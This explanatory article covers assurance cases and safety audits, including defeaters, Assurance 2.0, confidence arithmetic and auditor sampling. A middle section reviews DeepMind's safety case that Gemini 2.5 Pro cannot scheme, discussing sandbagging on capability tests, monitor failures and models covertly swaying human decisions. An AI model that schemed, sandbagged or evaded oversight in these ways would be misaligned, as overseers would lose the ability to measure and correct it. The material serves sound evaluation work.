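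*Eliminative argumentation* builds a case mainly from defeaters. The author states a claim, lists the reasons it might be false or unsupported, and then looks for evidence that removes each reason. Confidence grows as doubts are removed, not as favourable results accumulate. The shop's subclaim that staff repaired each fault within 10,000 sessions is open to doubt because the incident log might record when someone closed the ticket, even though the leak continued for another day. A hundred more log entries showing quick repairs would not remove this doubt, but one comparison between the log and the sessions might.

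The method depends on how hard the author looks for doubts. Someone who lists three easy doubts and removes them all has a perfect score, while a more thorough colleague who removes 15 out of 20 appears to have a weaker case. The number of doubts removed therefore means little until somebody else has tried to add to the list. *CoDefeater* (2024) examined whether language models could help by suggesting defeaters that the engineers had not thought of.

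### Assurance 2.0 and the remaining doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby made the search for defeaters central to their five-block form of CAE. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out their standard of proof, *indefeasibility*. The people making the case must deal with every doubt they have identified, and no credible doubt may remain that would change the conclusion. This falls short of certainty because some doubts always remain, but they must examine those doubts and decide to accept them.

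When someone raises a defeater, the people making the case have two honest responses. They can show by closer analysis that it is mistaken, or they can change the system or the case until it no longer applies. Either way they keep a record, much as engineers log hazards. If they cannot yet fully justify a step in the argument, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest attaching a side-warrant that reads "something missing here" and leaving it unsupported to mark the step as unfinished.

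The same scepticism applies to evidence. A result that fits the claim is worth little if it would also have fitted the opposite. One way to express this is a measure devised by the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, where e is the evidence and c is the claim:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose that the tool for finding orders by postcode, new in version 4.2, opened a hole in the shop's access controls. Testers who attacked version 4.1 would have obtained no records whether or not the hole existed. Both probabilities are 1, and the result is worth nothing:

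(1 − 1) / (1 + 1) = 0

Testers who attacked version 4.2 might have found such a hole nine times out of ten. The chance that they would obtain no records despite the hole is then 0.1, and their failure is strong evidence for the claim:

(1 − 0.1) / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.82

Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough ratings such as "low" and "high" to numbers like these. Much of the benefit comes from having to ask what the evidence would look like if the claim were false.

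A *counter-case*, which is an assurance case for the opposite of the top-level claim, takes the search further. A separate team can write it. For the shop, that team would try to show that the assistant leaked data in 30 or more sessions. It could start with the claims in the shop's own case. The shop claims that the database refuses requests for other customers' records, so the team would look for records that reach the assistant without passing through the database.

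A counter-case needs only one strong defeater to succeed. However, a team that works entirely on its own may raise objections unrelated to the original argument. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby had little experience of counter-cases and planned to evaluate them as people used the method.

### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a safety case in 2025 that covered its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. To do that, DeepMind reasoned, a model would need stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans. It would also need basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows facts about itself and its surroundings and can use them. In outline, the argument was:

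1. Severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness.
2. The model lacks at least one of them.
3. Therefore the model cannot cause severe harm.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers tried to refute DeepMind's argument. Each worked about one day a week for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months. DeepMind explained what it meant by the top-level claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers had little other contact with the company, unlike METR when it reviewed Anthropic's reports. They used Assurance 2.0, and Robin Bloomfield, one of its inventors, helped write the review, so this was not an independent trial of the method.

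The reviewers studied the method together but did their first reading of the safety case separately, so that each would form their own doubts. They then examined its purpose and scope, checked its logic and drew up a model of an AI system at work inside a company. Their model had 11 components, including tools, memory, monitoring software and human reviewers. DeepMind had tested one of them, the language model. The team also worked out how such a system could cause severe harm, weighed the test results and wrote counter-cases. Two members each searched one branch of the argument for defeaters, then criticised the other's work.

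Many of the reviewers' objections concerned the wording. DeepMind had not precisely defined "severe harm", "top human-level stealth" or "basic situational awareness". It described the setting as "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, a company with about 185,000 employees. Its headline claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which taken literally includes harm from simple mistakes, but its argument was only about scheming. Before they could continue, the reviewers had to define severe harm themselves, as a single incident that caused losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

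They then looked for counter-examples to the first premise. DeepMind had supported it by claiming that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident involved skilled concealment, since both changes went through an accepted route and the ordinary controls failed to stop them.

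One good counter-example refutes a claim that something cannot happen, and CrowdStrike is a good one. Knight Capital is weaker because its loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. Both incidents refute DeepMind's claim about oversight as worded. But because both were accidents, they show much less about DeepMind's real concern, which was whether someone could deliberately cause such harm undetected.

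The reviewers judged DeepMind's test results to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had set, but only weak evidence that it lacked such stealth in real use. Their ratings for situational awareness followed the same pattern. They expressed the ratings in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective.

DeepMind used 11 tests of situational awareness, but nine of them examined much the same ability, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model could also fail a test for reasons other than a lack of situational awareness, such as poor planning or clumsy use of tools. Most of the tests covered a single session, whereas a model in daily use may have a memory and receive information about its surroundings from people and software. These problems are undermining defeaters, and they explain why the same result can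 support a narrow claim well but a broad one badly.

### The three counter-cases

In one counter-case, reviewers argued that DeepMind could not use behavioural tests to show that a model lacked a dangerous ability, because it had not ruled out that the model might have deliberately done badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. They added that engineers typically want the probability of failure to be around one in a billion when a system could cause severe harm. By the calculation that gave the shop 300,000 sessions, a developer would need about three billion tests without a failure to show this with 95 per cent confidence, which no laboratory can do for each new model. The one-in-a-billion target comes from conventional safety-critical systems, however, and somebody would first have to argue that it is right for an AI model used inside a company.

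Another counter-case concerned human oversight, because DeepMind had not said who would review the model's work or who could stop it. The reviewers also doubted the comparison with human employees, because an AI can work faster and produce more than anyone has time to read, and people tend to trust automated systems too much. They could cite one of DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection.

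The remaining counter-case was about how DeepMind operated rather than about the model. Aviation and nuclear regulators examine how a company works as well as the test results for its product. The reviewers wanted evidence that DeepMind controlled updates to the model, protected its testing software from interference, gave someone the authority to stop a deployment, and had competent staff who could report mistakes without blame.

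These are all arguments that DeepMind had not shown the model was unable to cause severe harm. None is a counter-case in the full sense of *Assurance 2.0*, since none is an attempt to show that the model could cause such harm. Barrett and colleagues say themselves that the review left the top-level claim unproven but did not prove it false.

### What can be said for DeepMind

The reviewers could do this work only because DeepMind had published its argument and made its tests available. They praised the safety case as unusually explicit about its reasoning and possible weaknesses. DeepMind had already named ten of the 20 defeaters on their final list, including the small number of people in its human comparison groups. It still expected its conclusion to hold in the near future despite these doubts, but it did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable.

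DeepMind may never have meant the document to justify a decision. The reviewers came up with 14 possible purposes for it, from supporting a deployment to heading off regulation, and could not tell which was right. The published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, which suggests it had some role in the release, but DeepMind's later safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory.

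The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision anyway. They expected a log of hazards, numerical targets for reducing risk and an assessment of the remaining risk. A research paper proposing new tests needs none of these. DeepMind may also have such documents but not have published them, and one meeting might have resolved some of the objections. The review gives good reasons not to approve a deployment based on the published case alone. It does not show that DeepMind deployed the model carelessly, and the reviewers say that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

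Harsh reviews may also make companies less willing to publish. A developer that releases a detailed argument and names ten of its weaknesses invites more criticism than one that releases a page of test scores. Barrett and colleagues recognised this risk and tried to keep their criticism constructive. Readers can help by comparing a criticised safety case with what other developers have published rather than with a perfect one.

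### When the search for doubts may stop

A critic can always think of another doubt, but indefeasibility limits the search to doubts that are credible and would change the conclusion. The amount of work therefore depends on the margin between the leaks the claim allows and the leaks the evidence can't rule out. The shop's limits add up to 28 sessions with a leak, and its claim allows 29. A reviewer who suspects that the shop missed two sessions has to investigate, because 30 would make the claim false. If the shop had claimed only that it leaked data in fewer than one in 30,000 sessions, the claim would allow up to 99, and the reviewer could ignore many small doubts. A developer that wants a shorter audit can make a weaker claim or a safer system.

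Reviewers should also start with the doubts that matter most, so that only minor ones remain if time or money runs out. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a way to set this order. Authors must accept some doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system designed to survive two faults, with good reason to think this is enough. Further analysis can't rule out a third fault.

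Small doubts can add up to a large one. If each step in the argument is valid, the doubt about the top-level claim is at most the sum of the doubts about the claims beneath it:

d ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

Twenty residual doubts of 1 per cent each could therefore leave a total doubt of up to 20 per cent. The true figure may be much lower, and Bloomfield and Rushby call the rule highly conservative in many cases. But someone who accepts each doubt because it seems trivial may never notice the total.

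Doubts that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. Reviewers who work separately can estimate how many there are, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 defeaters and another finds ten, and six appear on both lists. The estimated total is:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers have found 16 defeaters, so about four probably remain. This estimate assumes that the reviewers search independently and that all defeaters are equally easy to find. Reviewers with similar training tend to overlook the same things, which makes the estimate too low. As a simpler check, Barrett and colleagues went back to the doubts they had written down on first reading. They had not followed up on a few significant ones, so even four person-months had not been enough to finish the search.

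Someone also needs the authority to end the attempt to prove a claim false. A developer wants to stop early, while a reviewer who earns a reputation by finding faults has reason to continue. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft shows the danger of leaving the decision to people who want to be finished. They signed it off during a slide presentation, with two-fifths of the risks still unresolved. It would be safer to have a named person who will answer for any harm accept each remaining doubt individually.

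Even then the decision is provisional. DeepMind applied its conclusion to the model's immediate successors for four months. The reviewers wanted measurable signs that would reopen the case sooner, because DeepMind was relying on the model lacking situational awareness and planning ability. DeepMind had commercial reasons to improve both, since they make a model more useful to customers.

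## Whether written-out arguments improve an auditor's judgement

Supporters of assurance cases expect a written argument to expose weak reasoning. Leveson fears that arguing for safety makes people overlook danger, and supporters of fixed criteria prefer a rule that two auditors would apply the same way. Experiments could help settle these disagreements, which are partly about how people behave, but researchers have run very few. They know even less about whether an auditor can combine different kinds of evidence into one level of confidence.

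### Does setting out an argument expose its flaws?

MITRE, an American research corporation, ran an early experiment on this question in 2004. It used a format devised by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, which splits an argument into six parts. In Toulmin's example, the claim is that Harry is a British citizen, and the grounds are that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant is that people born there are generally British citizens, and the backing is the law that makes them citizens. The qualifier is "presumably", and the rebuttal is "unless his parents were foreigners". The warrant serves the same purpose as a side-warrant in CAE.

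*An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism* (Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment with 22 MITRE employees interested in intelligence analysis. Twelve read an article arguing that better health care in the US could also be cheaper, and the other ten read one predicting that the Saudi monarchy would fall within ten years. The researchers had edited both articles to look reasonable but have serious gaps, such as no reply to obvious objections. Participants rated the soundness of the argument on a five-point scale, worked through a short tutorial, put the argument into Toulmin's format and then rated it again.

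Ratings of the health care article fell by 0.6 points on average, while those of the Saudi article hardly changed. The researchers had written the Saudi article to fit Toulmin's format, so its parts were already easy to see. They suggest the format may help most when an argument is badly organised.

The evidence for this is weak. The fall in the health care ratings was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall, but would not have been in a two-sided test. There was no control group, so a second look at the article might have lowered the ratings without any diagram. Because both articles were flawed, a participant who had only become more suspicious of everything would have seemed a better judge.

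Participants also diagrammed the same argument very differently. Their diagrams of the Saudi article contained from one to 22 grounds and from zero to nine rebuttals. If auditors differ this much, one auditor's diagram may be a poor guide to what the developer argued.

In the second half of the experiment, 20 participants saw somebody else's diagram of the article they had not yet read, and then read the article. They rated the health care argument 1.2 points less sound from the diagram than from the article. Participants found these diagrams hard to follow, and those who struggled most tended to mark the argument down most. Cheikes and colleagues think the lower ratings more likely came from this confusion than from the diagrams exposing gaps hidden in the prose.

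Reviewers need help spotting fallacies. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* describes work by Greenwell and colleagues, who found 45 fallacies in three safety arguments. The most common, with 16 instances, was giving reasons that did not suit the claim. Two reviewers each missed some fallacies that the other caught.

People who use assurance cases generally like them. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports interviews with nine practitioners, who found the cases useful for explaining safety arguments to colleagues from other disciplines. This is evidence about communication rather than judgement, since nobody counted the errors the practitioners found.

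It is also unclear whether a diagram is the best format. Heavner and Holloway (2017), in *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*, designed two alternatives for NASA, one in prose and one in tables, but did not test which worked better. They warn that repeating information can make readers more confident in a system than it deserves. A GSN diagram that shows the same test report under four goals might have this effect, even if every statement in it is true.

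### Asking engineers for doubts

Hobbs ran an experiment, described in 2015, on whether the notation people use influences the structure of their safety arguments. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, Hobbs (2019) cited it only as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias. Even a clear effect on structure would not show that reviewers catch more mistakes with a different notation.

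Hobbs's account of BlackBerry QNX is more informative. The company makes an operating system for safety-critical products. Between 2010 and 2016 it prepared six assurance cases for this system, all of which satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 case, its engineers kept GSN but added eliminative argumentation, the method of listing doubts and trying to remove them. They found more than 20 problems that the earlier cases had missed.

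One concerned an automatic check that programmers had to run on every code change. In earlier years, the engineers had asked whether programmers followed this rule, and both the programmers' answers and a random sample suggested they did. This time the engineers asked whether anyone could think of an occasion when somebody had not. Some programmers said that when a reviewer sent a change back, the revised version did not always come with new check results. This had worried them for some time but had never seemed serious enough to report.

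These were real problems in a product that had passed six times, which makes the result hard to dismiss. But the company had no second team using the old method in 2018 for comparison, and a seventh review might have found some of the problems anyway. The improvement may also have come from the question rather than the notation, in which case an auditor could get the same benefit by asking it in an interview.

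The most detailed study concerns the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at the European research organisation CERN. The system diverts the particle beams into a block of graphite before they can damage the machine. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) describes how three engineers and a doctoral student built an assurance case for this system from 12 public documents. The case took about 92 working days to build and had 506 elements, including 105 defeaters. Three senior CERN experts then reviewed it.

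The team had marked 102 of its 105 doubts as relevant, and the experts agreed about all 102. The experts also identified six relevant doubts that the team had missed or wrongly dismissed, so the team had found 102 of the 108 relevant doubts, or 94 per cent. Ten of the team's doubts concerned matters that the public documents did not cover in detail.

The 94 per cent figure is probably too high. The experts reviewed a finished case, so they were likely to think of doubts similar to those already in it, and a doubt that nobody thought of would not count as missing. The ten extra doubts were not in the documents, but CERN's engineers may have known about them for years. Viger and colleagues did not compare their method with another, so four capable people with three months and an ordinary checklist might have done as well. The three engineers also worked for a company that specialises in assurance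 cases.

The study contains one sign that the structure itself helped. The team worked on the four parts of the protection system separately, then looked for places where one part relied on another. It found six such dependencies, all while dealing with defeaters. For example, the absorbers could safely take a beam of normal density, but another part of the system had to ensure the density was normal. Separate reports on each part could easily have left this dependency out.

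### Language models as reviewers

An AI model can review a long case in minutes, which would help with a shortage of expert reviewers. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four existing GSN cases, whose subjects included a medical pump and a self-driving car. The models scored each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed) on four criteria, including whether the argument was easy to follow and whether it could withstand criticism. With three styles of instruction and five repetitions, this produced 960 reviews.

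The models' average scores were similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but their scores for particular cases rarely agreed. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and found values from −0.16 to 0.15. Kappa can understate agreement on five-point scales because it treats scores of 2 and 3 as no closer than scores of 1 and 5. Even so, a developer could have received quite different verdicts from different models.

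Some of the reviews were useful. The case for the painkiller pump contained two goals with the same label. One was that the pump would not deliver too much of the drug, and nothing in the case supported it. DeepSeek-R1 identified this gap and suggested suitable evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged both goals as unsupported, although the second had plenty of support. An auditor who trusted that review would have asked the developer for evidence that was already in the case.

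Nobody had an agreed list of the real flaws in these cases, so Yu and colleagues could not work out how many the models missed. Instead, one member of the team rated all the reviews for qualities such as usefulness. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the errors of these four are weak evidence of how a current model would perform.

Models may be better at suggesting doubts than at giving verdicts. *CoDefeater* compared GPT-3.5's doubts with those that human analysts had recorded for the CERN system and for the battery of a small drone. GPT-3.5, already an old model in 2024, fully matched more than half of the analysts' doubts and missed fewer than 15 per cent, although it was given only the claims about each system. It was weakest on doubts about unstated assumptions, such as the assumption behind one of CERN's claims that engineers were monitoring the right signal. It also suggested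 useful doubts that the analysts had not recorded, including that the drone might use extra power dodging birds. Viger and colleagues report that in later work on six assurance cases, engineers who had a model's suggestions thought of a broader range of doubts.

None of this shows whether structured arguments help. Yu and colleagues converted the GSN diagrams into structured text for the models to read, but didn't have any model review the same case written as an ordinary report.

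### An experiment on finding errors

A good experiment would give many auditors the same evidence about the same systems, with errors that the researchers had planted. One system might have a test of the wrong version, and another might have a missing route for data leaks. The researchers would randomly assign each auditor to one of four groups:

| | No request for doubts | Auditors must list doubts |
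|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary report** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **CAE or GSN case** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

If groups 3 and 4 found more errors than groups 1 and 2, the improvement would be due to the structure. If groups 2 and 4 found more errors than groups 1 and 3, it would be due to the request for doubts. BlackBerry QNX changed its question and its notation together, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated in its case.

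Some of the systems should have no planted errors, because otherwise an auditor who rejected everything would get a perfect score. All groups should have the same amount of time. The researchers would count errors found, false alarms and wrong final verdicts. Graydon suggested similar measurements to test whether translating arguments into formal logic is worthwhile, and also wanted to measure how well readers from different professions understood the formal versions. Where nobody knows the right answer, Graydon would check whether assessors agree, because if their answers differ widely, some must be wrong.

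The experiment would have to be much larger than MITRE's. Suppose each auditor looks for one planted error, and the structure raises the chance of finding it from 50 to 65 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this improvement, the researchers would need about 170 auditors with the structure and 170 without. They would need fewer if each auditor searched for several errors. Researchers could run the same experiment on current language models quickly and cheaply, but the results might not apply to people.

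### Adding up confidence in the subclaims

Even an auditor who has found every error has to decide how much confidence the remaining evidence justifies. Suppose that a top-level claim is true only if five subclaims are all true, that the five together are enough to establish it, and that the auditor is 95 per cent sure of each. If the subclaims are independent, so that the truth of one has no bearing on the others, the auditor can multiply:

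0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

Subclaims are often related, and the auditor may not know how. The rule for adding doubts still gives a minimum, because five doubts of 5 per cent come to at most 25 per cent:

1 − (5 × 0.05) = 0.75

| How the subclaims are related | Confidence in the top-level claim |
|---|---|
| No two of them can be false together | 75% |
| They are independent | About 77% |
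| They are all true or all false together | 95% |

An auditor who is 95 per cent sure of every part may well feel 95 per cent sure of the whole, but this is justified only in the case shown in the last row. The auditor would need to be 99 per cent sure of each subclaim to be 95 per cent sure of the top-level claim regardless of how the subclaims are related. If the auditor is also only 95 per cent sure of the side-warrant, which states that the list of subclaims is complete, the minimum falls to 70 per cent.

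An argument that needs every subclaim to be true is more likely to hold if the subclaims tend to fail together, but safeguards that back each other up are less reliable if they do. Suppose a developer uses two monitors, either of which can stop a harmful action, and each misses 5 per cent of such actions. If they fail independently, both miss 0.25 per cent. If they miss the same actions, that rises to 5 per cent, which is 20 times as many. An auditor therefore can't assume that treating failures as independent gives a cautious estimate. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a method that uses different calculations according to how dependent and how diverse the subclaims are.

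### How far a test should change an auditor's mind

The figure of 95 per cent for each subclaim needs a basis. One way to assess a piece of evidence is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how often the evidence would appear if the claim were true with how often if the claim were false.

Imagine a safety test that 90 per cent of safe systems pass, along with 30 per cent of unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 90/30, or 3. The auditor multiplies this by the *prior odds*, which are the odds that the system was safe before anyone saw the result. At even odds:

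1 × 3 = 3, or odds of 3 to 1, which is 75 per cent

If the test is run on 100 safe systems and 100 unsafe ones, it passes 90 of the safe systems and 30 of the unsafe ones, so 90 of the 120 that pass are safe.

Now suppose that 80 per cent of unsafe systems pass, perhaps because the questions have leaked into their training data. The ratio falls to 90/80, or about 1.1, and a pass raises the auditor's confidence from 50 per cent to only about 53 per cent. Safe systems pass as often as before, so a developer could truthfully advertise the same 90 per cent figure for both tests. The auditor also needs to know how often unsafe systems pass, which developers seldom report.

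The auditor's confidence after a test also depends on how likely the system was to be safe before it. If only one system in ten was safe, the better test would raise the auditor's confidence from 10 per cent to 25 per cent. Two auditors who agree about the test can therefore still disagree about the system if they started from different estimates.

Likelihood ratios put different kinds of evidence on the same scale. The shop's auditor could estimate how much more likely each result from a penetration test, an access log and a staff interview would be if the assistant did not leak data than if it did. If the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the claim is true, the auditor can multiply their ratios.

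Test results can easily fail to be independent. DeepMind's reviewers counted its 11 tests of situational awareness as only about three independent ones. If each result had a likelihood ratio of 3 and the starting odds were even, 11 independent results would give odds of 177,147 to 1. Three would give 27 to 1, or a probability of about 96 per cent, which leaves a doubt of nearly 4 per cent instead of almost none.

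### Bloomfield and Rushby's method

In their 2022 work on assessing confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby put logic before probability. They first ask whether the argument is sound, meaning that each step is valid and the lowest-level claims have good enough evidence. They judge the evidence with measures such as Kemeny and Oppenheim's. If it passes a chosen threshold, they treat the claim it supports as true in the argument.

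They calculate a probability for each claim only after that, working up from the evidence. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider a case from four perspectives: logic, probability, the search for defeaters, and the risks that remain.

Starting with logic makes sense because, if the shop forgot one way its assistant could leak data, a probability of 99 per cent for the routes it remembered would be misleading. A developer could also use high probabilities elsewhere in the case to hide a faulty step in the argument.

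But logic does not catch errors of meaning. Graydon gives the example of a computer program that is given the facts that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank. It validly deduces that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The shop could make the same mistake if "session" meant a single chat in its claim and a whole day's login in its incident log. None of the fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues found was strictly an error of logical form, so a logic checker might not have caught any of them.

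If the threshold for treating a claim as true is 95 per cent confidence, all five subclaims in the earlier example would pass and the top-level claim would follow, even though the auditor's confidence in it might be only 75 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby's later calculation of probabilities guards against this if someone carries it out.

### The dispute over precise numbers

Critics object that the inputs to these calculations are mostly guesses. Hobbs describes how a model can turn rough estimates such as "about 60%" and "about 75%" into a confidence of 78.73662772635 per cent. Rounding that to 79 per cent would make it look more reasonable, but it would still be a guess, and a manager who read it in a report might mistake it for a measurement.

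Two reviewers of DeepMind's safety case tried weighing its evidence in this way. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they found the exercise valuable because it forced them to ask whether each set of tests measured the right ability, whether the model had clearly done badly, and whether the result would carry over to real use. But they found the outputs "not directly useful". The tests overlapped, and the main disagreements were about what the tests measured, which no formula for combining results could resolve.

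This reflects two people's experience with one safety case, and they still recommended the exercise to reviewers who have time for it. But an auditor could ask their three questions without writing down any numbers.

Rough numbers can still be good enough for comparisons. Suppose the shop's auditor has about 10 per cent doubt about access to records, 3 per cent about recall of training data and 1 per cent about repairs. Halving the largest doubt would take five points off the total, while removing the smallest entirely would take off only one. The auditor should therefore spend the next week on access to records, even if the true figure for access were 7 per cent. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) uses confidence figures to find the parts of a case where more confidence would help most. Hobbs had complained in 2019 that GSN's lack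 of numbers made such an analysis harder.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* similarly presents the method as useful for comparisons even if it cannot give a reliable absolute figure, and leaves open whether the numbers justify the effort. It also mentions a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence, so there is little experience to draw on.

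Rating confidence in words instead of numbers only partly solves the problem. Reviewers may disagree about whether the same support is "moderate" or "weak", and nobody can calculate the combined doubt from five subclaims rated "moderate". With numerical ratings, someone can at least check later whether the claims an auditor rated at 90 per cent turned out to be true nine times out of ten.

### Testing the numbers against outcomes

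Researchers have rarely made such checks. Viger and colleagues mention a review of 12 proposed ways to calculate confidence in an assurance case, which found cases where some gave untrustworthy results. They also describe an experiment with 31 master's students, in which the rules for combining confidence matched the students' judgements about as well as those judgements were consistent. This shows that the rules can reproduce people's judgements, but not whether those judgements are correct.

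Researchers could test this by building 40 versions of the shop's assistant and planting a leak in half of them. They would give every auditor the same evidence about each version and ask how likely it was to be free of leaks. One group would answer directly. A second would estimate the probability of each subclaim and combine the figures by Bloomfield and Rushby's method. A third would do the same, discard the figures and then give an overall judgement.

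The researchers could score each answer by squaring the difference between the auditor's stated probability that a version has no leak and the truth, counted as 1 if it has no leak and 0 if it has one. An auditor who said 75 per cent would score about 0.06 if the version had no leak and 0.56 if it had one, so lower scores are better. If the second group had the best average, the numbers would be worth having. If the third group did equally well, the DeepMind reviewers would be right that the value lies in the exercise. The researchers should also ask every auditor whether to release each version, because a more accurate probability is of little use if it never changes a decision.

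This experiment would test the auditor's estimates only for fairly common failures. Half the assistants in it leak, but a developer may want to claim that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million. An auditor whose estimates are accurate near 50 per cent could still be wrong about that figure by a factor of a thousand, and no experiment of a practical size would reveal the error.

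## How auditors choose which claims and records to check

No audit has time to collect all the evidence. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months and covered one argument about one model. Brundage and colleagues (2026) warn that auditors of AI companies can easily end up examining what is most legible instead of what is most risky, often without meaning to. An auditor who starts with the records is likely to make this mistake, because a developer's tidiest records tend to describe work that already runs well. It is safer to start with the claims and choose the records last.

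### Claims the developer makes and claims it leaves out

*Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022) advises inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to work out what a safety case should contain before they read much of it. Inspectors who start by reading tend to absorb the operator's view of what matters, and a list of expectations helps them notice what is missing. Dallas thinks omissions are often the most serious faults, and they are easy to overlook because the document may not mention the subject.

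Before reading the shop's case, the auditor might expect it to include claims about chats, emails, the assistant's standing instructions, and what the AI model's supplier does with the conversations it processes. The case doesn't cover the standing instructions or whether the supplier keeps copies of live chats. Any such copies wouldn't affect the shop's claim, which is only about what one customer learns about another, but many customers would want to know about them.

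For an audit of a whole AI company, Brundage and colleagues suggest four categories of risk, which can serve as a list of expectations:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Criminals use a model to carry out cyberattacks |
| Unintended behaviour | An AI agent permanently deletes important files |
| Information security | A thief copies the model or customers' data |
| Emergent social phenomena | Users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot |

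They compared these categories with companies' own policies and with frontier AI laws. The policies fully covered only information security. The laws of California and New York left out the last category, which includes emotional dependence, so an auditor who took the list of claims from those two laws would not ask about it.

Brundage and colleagues also checked their categories against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The categories covered all of them except incidents that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm. This is evidence that the categories cover harms that become public. It is weaker evidence about harms inside companies, such as an undetected theft, which would not appear in the database.

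### Checking that the claim matches the test

The auditor next compares each claim with the evidence offered for it. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), recommends asking what exactly the developer is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match.

The guide's main example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions whose scores companies often cite as evidence that a model can reason. A high score shows that the model answers such questions well. Reasoning is a *construct*, an abstract quality that can't be measured directly, so the developer also has to argue that the questions measure it. Arithmetic accuracy is a *criterion*, which can be measured directly. An arithmetic test could support the claim that a model works as a calculator, but not the claim that it is intelligent.

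Suppose the shop's website promises that "our assistant keeps your data private", but the shop tested only how often customers received each other's data between July and September. Privacy also concerns what staff and suppliers see, so the test covers only part of the promise. Reading another 100,000 sessions would not help, because they would only support the same narrow claim. The shop has to narrow its promise or collect a different kind of evidence. The auditor can find this gap in an afternoon, before paying for any tests.

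Answering the second question also requires care with reported figures. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how developers report tests in which a model rarely or never succeeded at a dangerous task. Google's report on Gemini counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in five to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. Auditors cannot count those attempts as separate trials of the same thing. Some reports give a rate of 0 per cent without the number of trials, which could mean no successes in 20 trials, or three in 1,000 rounded down.

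### Ranking the claims

*Materiality* is the point at which an error or omission is large enough to change what a reader of the audit would decide. Financial auditors usually set it as a sum of money. *AS 2315* is the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under *AS 2315*, auditors set a *tolerable misstatement*, the largest error they can accept in the part of the accounts they are testing. They ordinarily set this lower than the figure for the whole account, because errors in other parts may add to the total.

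The shop's limits leave a margin of only one session, so an error of two in any branch is material to anyone who holds the shop to its exact words. A customer deciding whether to open the chat window would hardly care whether the total was 28 or 30, but might care a great deal about a single leak that gave someone's new address to a violent former partner.

The PCAOB similarly asks auditors to consider the cause of an error as well as its size. Fraud usually calls for a wider inquiry than an honest mistake. If an employee deleted one entry from the shop's incident log to hide a leak, the auditor would have to doubt the rest of the log, even though only one session was involved.

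AI auditors have no equivalent of the sum of money that accountants use as a threshold. Brundage and colleagues note that people in the field have not agreed how large a change in a system's capabilities should trigger a new certification. Until they agree, each auditor should state a threshold before the work begins, so that readers can judge whether it suits their needs.

Once the auditor knows which errors would matter, they can rank the claims by how serious the consequences would be if a claim were false, how doubtful it is, and how much of the argument depends on it. Dallas likewise directs inspectors mainly to areas of high significance, novelty or uncertainty.

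| Claim in the shop's case | If it is false | Doubt | What rests on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list of ways data could leak is complete | Any number of leaks could go uncounted | High, because nobody has read the standing instructions | The whole case |
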